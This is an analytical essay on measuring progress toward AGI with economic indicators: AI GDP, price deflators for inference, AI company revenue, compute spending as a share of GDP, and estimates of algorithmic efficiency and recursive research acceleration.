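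Growth is still useful as confirmation. If Kokotajlo is right that hardly anything except AI could speed up the world economy in the next couple of decades, several years of 20% growth would be excellent evidence that transformative AI had arrived. His point about cause and effect strengthens this inference, but the evidence may come too late to be useful. Kokotajlo thinks the share prices of AI companies are significantly better than world GDP for earlier warning, though some of the same objections apply to them.

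The objections are weakest against treating economic output as a source of inputs to AI. His temperature comparison fails here because economic output pays for chips, whereas warm weather doesn't pay for coal. Even at a steady 3% growth rate, the world adds about $3.6 trillion to its yearly output, roughly 16 times what the United States spent on AI compute in 2025. AI budgets can therefore grow very quickly in an ordinary economy if investors put a slightly larger share of output into AI. They can also shrink without a recession. Khaleej Times reports that the IMF lists a reassessment of AI's profitability among the main risks to growth. Such a reassessment could cause investment to collapse while the rest of the economy still had plenty of money to spend.

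## The case for measuring the AI sector on its own

Some economists want to measure the AI sector itself because they think GDP is too broad and raw compute too narrow. World output is so large that a boom or collapse in AI can go unnoticed in it, while a count of operations misses improvements in the models.

Official statistics make this hard, because they spread AI across cloud computing, data processing, software publishing and professional services. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), three economists at the BEA, observe that researchers have written a lot about the uses of AI but know little about its production. The most ambitious attempt to fill that gap is Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy*. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he wrote the paper in his other roles.)

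### From electricity to spending

AI companies don't publish how much computing they do, so Korinek and McKelvey start from electricity. Each type of chip draws a known amount of power, and the power that data centres use therefore shows roughly how long their chips ran:

1. They combine estimates of data centres' electricity use with estimates of the mix of chips inside them. This gives the hours that each type of chip worked.
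2. They multiply those hours by what each chip costs to rent. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so the result is what its computing would have cost on the rental market.
3. They use each chip's speed to convert the hours into H100-equivalents.

Suppose a data centre uses a million kilowatt-hours and each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws one kilowatt. The chips ran for a combined million hours, which at $2 per chip-hour is $2 million of compute.

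By this method, the United States spent $37 billion on AI compute in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Compute grew faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar. It grew about 3.1-fold a year, from 1.09 million to 10.7 million H100-equivalents, while spending grew about 2.4-fold a year.

The electricity figures are projections from 2024, so the total for 2025 is partly a forecast. Korinek and McKelvey also keep the rental price of each chip type constant over time. They check their results against global chip sales and consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in geography. But the sales method shows global spending growing by 291% in 2024, about twice the American rate, so the check is better evidence for the overall pattern than for any single year.

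### The price of a fixed level of performance

Korinek and McKelvey need a deflator to convert spending into output. For inference, they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many companies' models. Companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word.

The price index groups models into tiers by performance and uses the lowest price in each tier. It compares each month's prices with the previous month's and multiplies the monthly changes together. A new tier joins the index only in the month after it first appears, so the arrival of an expensive new model doesn't look like inflation.

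By this measure, the price of a token at a fixed level of performance falls by about 97% a year, or 35-fold. But models have also been giving longer answers, by a factor of about 2.2 each year. A customer has to buy 2.2 times as many tokens to get an answer, so the price of the answer falls by less:

35 / 2.2 ≈ 16

Spending on inference grew 2.45-fold in 2024, and each dollar bought 16 times as much. Inference output therefore grew about 39-fold (2.45 × 16). The figure for 2025 is almost the same.

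For training, they multiply the growth in physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is nearly threefold a year, and find that training output grows almost ninefold. They assume that inference and training each use half of the compute, so they weight the two equally and arrive at total growth of nearly 2,300% a year, or about 24-fold.

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for only a quarter of the 39-fold growth in inference and better chips for about 7%, leaving nearly 70% to other factors. The policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) names algorithmic progress as the largest force behind AI's growth. It is also the hardest to observe, so the largest contribution to the headline figure is the least well understood.

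### AI as an island

Korinek and McKelvey then ask how much value AI adds after subtracting the cost of its inputs. They imagine that every data centre and AI lab is on one island, which imports electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy and exports AI services to it. AI GDP is the island's GDP, meaning its final output minus its imports.

| Part of AI GDP in 2025 | Billions of dollars |
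|---|---|
| Training compute, counted as investment | 109.6 |
| AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Labour in data centres | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The island also imports its chips. A chip adds the same amount to investment as to imports, so it has no effect on AI GDP the year it arrives. It contributes later through the computing it does.

Several of these lines are assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey set revenue from AI services at 1.5 times the cost of inference compute, and labour for those services at a tenth of that cost. As a result, AI GDP in current dollars is 1.13 to 1.14 times compute spending in all three years, so for now a forecaster can learn very little from AI GDP that they couldn't learn from compute spending.

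Real AI GDP, by contrast, rises from $42 billion in 2023 to $1.1 trillion in 2024 and $31.2 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 prices. The 2025 figure is roughly what that year's AI output would have cost at 2023 prices, though buyers would have bought far less at those prices. So even though the figure is more than a quarter of gross world product, it doesn't mean that AI did a quarter of the world's work.

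We can also do the calculation in 2025 prices, which puts AI GDP at about $340 million in 2023 and about $251 billion in 2025. Growth is still 744-fold, but the AI sector is no longer as big as a superpower's economy.

AI can grow so fast without becoming a large part of the economy because the price of the island's exports falls almost as quickly as their volume rises. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to "immiserizing growth", the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's term for a country that produces more but gains nothing because its export prices collapse.

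They also calculate an upper bound for the effect on the wider economy. If all the improvement in AI services had passed directly into final goods, it would have added two percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and four points in 2025. For comparison, the IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3% in 2026. They don't claim that this happened, and they say that AI mismeasurement is not yet large enough to change the headline figures materially.

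Their argument is mainly about the future. Earlier computers and the internet still needed people to use them, which limited how much they could add to output. AI might replace people instead. Buyers would then compare its price with human wages rather than with the price of last year's model, and its price might fall more slowly. Growth in AI's capacity could then show up in GDP, perhaps abruptly. Someone tracking AI GDP would already have seen that capacity growing.

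AI is already cheap compared with wages for some tasks. A post by Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3% as much as people on tasks of a length that the models can complete half the time. For those tasks, the failure rate is probably a bigger obstacle than the price. Total costs per task have risen, but the post attributes this to models taking on longer tasks.

### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

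Researchers disagree widely about the deflator. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark, or standard test. This gives the cost of the whole test, so it accounts for longer answers. They then estimated how that cost changed over time for models with the same score.

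Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year. Across all models, the decline was nearly half as fast. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. Removing the effect of cheaper hardware from the price trend for these models leaves an estimated threefold yearly gain from algorithms. That is far less than the unexplained remainder of about 12-fold a year in Korinek and McKelvey's inference figures.

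Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. He estimates how price depends on capability across all the models on sale, then measures how that relationship shifts over time. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year. An index that tracks only each model's own price fell by 7% a year, because companies mostly offer better value by releasing new models rather than by cutting the prices of old ones.

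Epoch AI, by contrast, puts the decline at 13-fold a year. Its researchers look for the cheapest way to complete a task at a given level of performance, across different models and amounts of reasoning. The table applies each estimate to the growth in American spending, roughly 2.4-fold a year.

| Estimate | Price after a year, starting from $100 | Implied yearly growth in inference output |
|---|---|---|
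| Korinek and McKelvey | $6 | 39-fold |
| Epoch AI | $8 | 32-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | $10 to $20 | 12- to 24-fold |
| Zhu (price per token) | $60 | 4-fold |

The first estimate implies growth of about 1,500-fold over two years, and the last implies about 16-fold. Zhu's period is later than the others, which explains part of the gap. In his data, prices fell during 2025 but not from January to July 2026.

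How fast AI prices fall also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the best scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold. Zhu also found that the price of the cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 fell about 1.6-fold a year. By July 2026, most models on sale easily exceeded that level. AI prices therefore probably fell very fast for demanding work and much more slowly for easy work.

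Zhu's figures are per token, so if answers kept getting longer, the price of a completed task fell by less. If answers lengthened 2.2-fold a year, as Korinek and McKelvey estimate, the cost per answer would have risen by about a third. The available data can't show whether this happened. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, included a result for completed tasks, which he withdrew in November. That result applied token counts from the summer of 2026, the only ones he had, to earlier months. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's lowest prices, so they can't be used to test its 13-fold estimate.

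A deeper problem is that models may have seen the benchmark questions during training. Zhu checked nine of the tests that link older models to newer ones and found signs of this in six. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but in one version of his index it cut the yearly fall in price from 59% to 32%. The index is more sensitive because it depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on which is better. Korinek and McKelvey's deflator could have the same problem, because a cheap model that had memorised test questions would be placed in too high a tier and make that tier look cheaper than it is.

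The best choice of deflator also depends on its purpose. The price of the cheapest model at each level matters most to customers who are always ready to switch. Korinek and McKelvey apply that price to all inference spending, although many customers stay with more expensive models. They note that people use powerful models for simple tasks, so 39-fold looks too high as an estimate of what customers received. Even with Zhu's slower price decline, inference output grows fourfold a year, so Korinek and McKelvey's broader claim that AI is growing far faster than ordinary statistics suggest doesn't depend on the exact deflator.

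### What a better score is worth

Even a perfect measure of benchmark performance would not measure value. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, points out that extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to some point and much less after it. If a model already summarises a customer's emails well, a model that scores twice as high doesn't make the summaries twice as valuable. A 2,000% increase in quality-adjusted AI output therefore doesn't mean that AI is worth 2,000% more to the people who use it.

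In November 2026, Epoch AI found a similar gap when it tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This is one employer's judgement, but it shows that even the highest-scoring models can fall short of what a company would require before giving them a job.

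Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain. They say their numbers show the potential for a large impact but can't show whether it will happen. *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, a review of their paper, recommends reading the numbers the same way and suggests publishing AI accounts with a range for each figure. A range would help a lot because a reader who sees only "$31 trillion" can't tell how much of it comes from the deflator.

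Like effective compute, real AI GDP rises partly because benchmark scores rise. This limits its use as a measure of progress toward AGI, because a forecaster can't treat it as independent confirmation that higher scores reflect that progress.

### Revenue

Analysts who measure revenue don't have to judge the quality of AI themselves, because customers judge it when they decide what to pay. A company that pays $1 million for AI presumably expects at least that much value from it, whatever the model's test scores.

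Revenue figures in the news are often "run rates", which scale a recent month or quarter up to a full year. These reports often come from unnamed sources, and a run rate can be far above what a company has earned. One example is Anthropic, which published its accounts before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a run rate of about $68 billion. But the filing's figures for headcount and revenue per employee imply that Anthropic earned only about $35 billion over the previous 12 months. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the first version of the filing left the space for run-rate revenue blank.

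| Anthropic in 2026 | Revenue | Growth over the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 145% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Anthropic earned a total of $5.0 billion from 2023 to 2025. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that its growth then slowed sharply. Revenue would grow about 36-fold in a year at the second quarter's rate, but less than fivefold at the third quarter's. AI progress is unlikely to have slowed that much in three months, so quarterly revenue is too erratic to track capability closely.

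Still, the filing has some evidence that customers found the models increasingly useful. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so the growth can't have come only from new customers. The increased spending could be due to better models, customers learning to use them, or tasks that use more tokens, and the filing's totals don't separate these.

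Adding up different companies' revenue also counts some dollars twice. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI, and much of that is also revenue for its suppliers. AI GDP is better here in principle because it subtracts what the sector buys from outside.

### Forecasting from revenue

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, added revenue to its model of AI timelines in August 2026. The group wants to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

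The method has two parts. The AI Futures Project first estimates how the leading developer's revenue rises with capability. So far, revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

revenue after a gain of x points = revenue today × 10^(x/15)

It then guesses how much revenue the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and uses that guess to infer the capability required and the date. For example, if that revenue were 100 times today's, the index would have to rise by 30 points, which would take two years at the group's current pace of 15 points a year.

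This method is more flexible than drawing a line through past revenue, because it can allow for a slowdown in data-centre construction or for AI speeding up its own development. But the group says the method leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as higher profit margins or a larger share of compute going to customers. The group also doubts that the tenfold rule will last, and expects revenue to grow only five- to sevenfold each year from now on. If the index keeps rising by 15 points a year, each tenfold increase in revenue will correspond to a rise of about 18 to 21 points.

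The group prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, and it also uses a third method based on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if the same forecasters had not guessed the key numbers for every method. They acknowledge that they may have subconsciously biased their guesses toward their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing the numbers.

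Ege Erdil, co-author of the paper on explosive growth, has used revenue to argue for longer timelines. AI companies earn very little compared with the world's total wages, which suggests that AI still can't do most of the work people value, however well it does on tests. Davidson estimated the world's wage bill at about $50 trillion a year, and Anthropic's revenue run rate is 0.14% of that.

The small size of today's AI revenue is good evidence about what AI can do now, but its value as a forecast depends on how fast revenue grows. Revenue starting at Anthropic's run rate would reach $50 trillion in less than three years if it grew tenfold each year, in six years if it tripled each year and in nine and a half if it doubled. A long timeline therefore needs a reason for growth to slow down. The small size of today's revenue isn't such a reason, but there are some obvious ones, such as the cost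 of chips and the time companies need to reorganise.

AI might also never earn $50 trillion, even if it could do all the work. When several companies sell similar systems, competition pushes the price down toward the cost of running them, which could be far below a human wage. Erdil's comparison could then show a large gap long after AI had caught up with human workers.

### When revenue and capability separate

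Revenue is price times quantity, and better AI can lower the price while raising the quantity. If the price of an answer falls 16-fold and customers ask for eight times as many, revenue halves. If they ask for 40 times as many, it rises 2.5-fold. The same technology could produce either result, depending on how much demand grows when the price falls.

Competition has a similar effect, because when a rival catches up, a company may have to cut its prices even though its own model is as good as before. Gundlach and colleagues found that closed models, which only their owners can offer or license, fell in price slightly faster than open-weight models, and they attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins. By November 2025, open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and middle prices on the study's science benchmark, while closed models mostly held the top scores. A developer's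 revenue may therefore depend more on its lead over competitors than on how good its models are.

Revenue also excludes AI that people use without paying. Korinek and McKelvey's method includes free use because it starts from electricity and chips instead of what customers pay, but it doesn't distinguish useful answers from useless ones.

The most important AI use missing from revenue figures may be inside the AI companies. Financial Express reports that Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. Anthropic doesn't charge itself for that work, so it doesn't count as revenue. If a company kept its best system for its own research, capability could rise quickly while revenue stayed flat, and people worried about a sudden takeoff would most want to detect this case.

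Profit tracks capability even less closely, because it also depends on costs, prices and competitors. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, while its revenue rose by nearly half. Its net loss for the first nine months was about $104 billion, mostly because accounting rules required it to revalue notes and other obligations that investors held. The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had nonetheless agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI developed systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a test that is easier to apply in a contract than a definition of intelligence.

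## Does AI progress follow the resources spent on it?

A forecaster can measure progress toward AGI in resources only if AI spending is a predictable share of economic output and capability rises predictably with that spending. The first condition has failed badly in recent years because the share of output spent on AI has multiplied. The second has held up better, though nobody knows precisely how much of the progress is due to compute.

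### AI's rising share of output

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon spent about $410 billion on chips, buildings and other long-lived assets in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). This would raise their spending from 0.35% of world output to nearly 0.6%, or from about 1.3% of American GDP (roughly $31 trillion in 2025) to about 2.2%. These percentages are only a guide to scale, since the companies also buy warehouses and build a good deal abroad. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year.

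The narrower American series from Korinek and McKelvey shows the same thing. Spending on AI compute rose from about 0.13% of GDP in 2023 to 0.7% in 2025. It grew 2.4-fold a year while GDP in current dollars grew by about 5% a year, so on a logarithmic scale economic growth explains about a twentieth of the increase and the rising share of GDP explains the rest.

The argument for cumulative output fails because it assumes that the share of output that goes to AI is constant. Americans spent about $127 billion on AI compute in 2023 and 2024 together, and by the end of 2025 the running total was nearly $350 billion. That total almost tripled in a year when cumulative output grew by about 3%. Counting universities and power grids as AI resources would make the share steadier, but they have changed too little since GPT-4 to explain much of the difference between that model and today's.

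Anthropic is a more extreme case. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is about 90 times as much, while the world economy grew by roughly a tenth.

### A ceiling on the share

A defender of cumulative output can reply that the share can't rise like this for long. Here is what happens if American spending on AI compute keeps growing 2.4-fold a year and GDP grows by 5% in current dollars:

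| Year | Spending on AI compute | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.22 trillion | 0.7% |
| 2026 | $0.53 trillion | 1.6% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 3.7% |
| 2028 | $3.0 trillion | 8.5% |
| 2029 | $7.3 trillion | 19% |

The 2029 figure is close to what the country now invests in everything, including houses and roads. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the possibility that "we 'run out of GDP'" among the best arguments against an acceleration in AI.

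If the ceiling is 10% of GDP, spending would reach it a little over three years after 2025. The exact ceiling has little effect on the date, because spending more than doubles relative to GDP every year. Spending would take only ten months longer to reach 20% of GDP, or to reach 10% in an economy twice the size.

After that, spending on AI could grow only as fast as the economy. A dollar buys about 1.3 times as much compute each year as the year before by Korinek and McKelvey's figures, or 1.4 times as much if chips double in efficiency every two years. With 3% economic growth as well, compute would grow by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 a year instead of 3, and a tenfold increase would take six to eight years instead of two.

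So the constant-share assumption might start to hold around 2029. Even then, output would account for only about a tenth of the growth in compute, and better chips for the rest. The reply is a good reason to expect a slowdown, but it gives little support for using cumulative output as a measure of AI progress.

### Chips, power and money

Growth could also slow before spending reaches any such ceiling. In January 2026, one of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's total AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold a year. By October, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. The two figures are compatible because the first is for total capacity and the second is for new sales. But if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in total capacity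 will slow toward that rate.

In a collection of posts headed *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expects no data centre to have much more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which it expects growth to return to trend. Such a plateau would be weaker evidence of a slowdown in computing power than a fall in total chip sales, because a company can use several data centres at once.

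Power is a growing constraint. In January 2026, AI data centres already had about as much power capacity as New York State uses at its peak. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. That is about 12% of what four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

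People disagree more about money. The Information's report on a panel of executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda calls capital the primary bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and puts the total investment needed by 2030 at nearly $7 trillion. Spread over five years, the yearly amount would be about twice what the four big companies plan to spend in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

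Revenue supports Epoch AI's view for now. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled in a year to more than $40 billion. Its compute spending has also been tripling each year. OpenAI therefore needs larger sums from investors every year, but not a larger multiple of its revenue. Anthropic had more demand than its servers could handle in spring 2026, and *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes paying customers running into usage limits and outages. The smaller cloud companies on The Information's panel may well find it harder to raise capital than AI developers do, so both accounts could be right about the companies they describe.

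### What slower compute growth would do

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of tasks the model can complete half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what happens to this measure if compute grows more slowly.

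Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. Both time horizon and compute grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. Put together, these imply

growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of time horizon.

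Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029 if the old trend continued, but not until 2033 under OpenAI's forecast. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more, because more of the progress toward them would come after growth slows.

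The ceiling described above would slow progress more. If yearly growth in compute fell from 3.1-fold to 1.4-fold, its exponential growth rate would drop by about 70%. If time horizons double every seven months now and their growth slowed in proportion, they would then take about two years to double.

Whitfill and colleagues leave human researchers out of their main model, but this matters less than it seems to. When they include a growing number of researchers, halving compute growth still slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%. Other assumptions matter a lot. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, the delay in reaching week-long tasks grows from two years to seven. The model also assumes that AI cannot speed up research without more compute.

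Recent progress also fits poorly with the rule that time horizons grow in proportion to compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) finds that the capabilities of the best models began to improve almost twice as fast around April 2024, and the doubling time of METR's time horizons may have shortened from seven months to four in the same year. Growth in chip sales had slowed by then. The 2023 surge in chip sales could have had a delayed effect, but Ho and colleagues think the likelier cause is the spread of reasoning models, an improvement in method. Compute therefore seems to be a good guide to progress over many years but not over a year or two.

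### How much comes from better algorithms?

In Korinek's figures, cited earlier, algorithms account for about 40% of the growth in effective compute. That share depends on one estimate of algorithmic efficiency, and many others now exist.

The usual reference, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), fitted a scaling law to models from 2012 to 2023, with extra terms that let each year's methods get more out of the same data and parameters. It found an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues used benchmark scores instead and got sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons and got 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, but warns that this guess might vary from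 day to day.

At the high end, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of AI, puts the gain at 16- to 60-fold for models from 2023 to 2025. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* reports a 1.6-fold gain from algorithms alone, with data and model size unchanged. The last column assumes that training compute grows fourfold a year.

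| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Share of growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 25% |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3-fold | 44% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 47% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold | 56% |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 62% |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 67–75% |

The highest estimate is almost 40 times the lowest, but compute's share of progress only ranges from a quarter to three quarters, because it depends on logarithms. Compute therefore probably accounts for about half of the progress, and it is hard to justify a direct contribution below a quarter. Ho, Denain and colleagues get a similar result with a different method. On their scale, the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, and about 0.3 of that would have happened with no extra compute. Their range for the 0.3 figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so their data are also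 consistent with a much smaller or larger role for algorithms.

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the spread comes from a single hard-to-measure number, which is how much capability extra compute buys when nothing else changes. Ho, Denain and colleagues calculate

yearly efficiency gain = e^(b/k)

where b is the yearly improvement at fixed compute and k is the improvement from multiplying compute by e, about 2.7. With b at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the gain is almost sixfold. They got k by comparing small and large models within three generations of Meta's Llama, which each used the same training recipe. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a gain of about fourfold. Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and about twentyfold. If compute appears to buy less, algorithms have to explain more, and the exponential turns a modest difference in k into a huge one.

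MIRI's estimate also measures something different, which is the least compute anyone needs over time to match a level of capability that some model has already reached. Companies that are catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of its "teacher" with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Catch-up figures therefore help predict how soon a competitor will match the leader, but they overstate how much the leader gains from better algorithms. Even for catch-up, MIRI's figure is 60-fold when it gives each capability level a subjective weight and 16-fold when it takes the median.

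How much credit algorithms get also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, because an old method can reach it with a bit more compute. The old method could not have reached a hard target with any realistic amount of compute, so algorithms get nearly all the credit there. The choice of test makes a similar difference. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. A tenfold yearly gain would have reduced it ten-million-fold over the same period.

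*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three other figures, which imply that the compute requirement halves every 8, 6 and 7½ months. These figures support each other less than their closeness suggests, because one comes from training compute, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and one comes from the prices customers pay to use finished models.

Finally, much of the progress credited to algorithms may come from better data. Epoch AI's review notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for their models, and that one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Progress may therefore still partly follow spending, since developers pay for better data to improve their models. But a forecaster who counts only computing operations will think the model improved without extra resources.

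### Do better algorithms need more compute?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If they have more ideas than they have compute to test, algorithmic progress will also follow compute, and splitting the credit between algorithms and compute becomes misleading.

The best evidence for this comes from methods that help more at larger scale. Epoch AI's review describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000. Someone who compared an old model with a new one would see an enormous improvement in algorithms, though much of it comes from using one old invention with far more compute. The 20,000 figure is very uncertain because it extrapolates far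 beyond the tested range, but the gap clearly widened within that range.

Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes research that found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to discover and check.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of the idea, in which capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. If compute is 10 and algorithmic quality is 100, capability is 100, and doubling algorithmic quality adds nothing. They also offer an innocent explanation, which is that developers have been scaling up for years and so have looked for methods that work at scale. With a fixed amount of compute, developers might have looked for and found different methods.

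Nobody has settled how well researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. An attempt to estimate this from AI companies' wages and compute prices was inconclusive. In its review, Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and it thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. I think this is evidence that progress doesn't strictly depend on larger training runs, but it could still depend on total research compute, which kept growing.

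### Exponential inputs and steady progress

The method of Ho, Denain and colleagues also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. Scores approach 100% on easier benchmarks and 0% on harder ones. Because each generation of models shares some benchmarks with the next, the method can put very weak and very strong models on one scale even if no single benchmark suits both.

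*AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and a later estimate is 14. Over roughly the same period, AI compute in the United States grew about threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the index rises by 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. A steady rise of about 15 points a year therefore corresponds to effective compute growing about tenfold a year.

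This looks like sharply diminishing returns, but it is hard to tell because the apparent rate of progress depends on the units. Ho, Denain and colleagues find that a linear rise in capability on their index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, which double every four or five months.

The history of research gives a firmer reason to expect diminishing returns. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required an ever-growing amount of research, according to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues.

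Suppose a team raises algorithmic efficiency from 1 to 3 in a year. If a team of the same size adds the same amount each year after that, efficiency reaches 5 in the second year and 7 in the third, so annual growth falls from 200% to 67% and then to 40%. Tripling efficiency again, from 3 to 9, would take three times as much research as the first tripling, and tripling it once more would take nine times as much.

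AI progress has roughly followed growth in the resources spent on it. In the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the staff of leading developers has grown two- to threefold each year, the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Progress has been steady because these inputs kept multiplying. If they stopped growing, AI would still improve, but more and more slowly. This is why the ceiling on AI's share of economic output matters, and why the growth rate of resources is more useful to a forecaster than their size.

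### When AI does the research

The pattern would change if AI supplied more of the research itself, creating the kind of feedback loop in Davidson's model. Cunningham and colleagues call it a "self-sustaining acceleration" if this loop is strong enough to speed up progress with no growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute. They multiply three numbers:

return to research × extra research per index point × index points from better algorithms

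The loop sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. The paper sets the first number at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, and the third at 6.5. The second must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, which means that a model one point higher on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

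The actual productivity gain per point seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when AI did not clearly speed up engineers. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, which works out to 9% a point, but Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, and a twofold gain would be about 4% a point.

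But the 15% threshold relies on the estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency grows sixfold a year and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9%. If efficiency grows tenfold, it falls to about 7%, which is below Anthropic's reported gain. However, research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would mean a lower return to research and a higher threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that AI has not reached a self-sustaining acceleration is therefore reasonable but uncertain.

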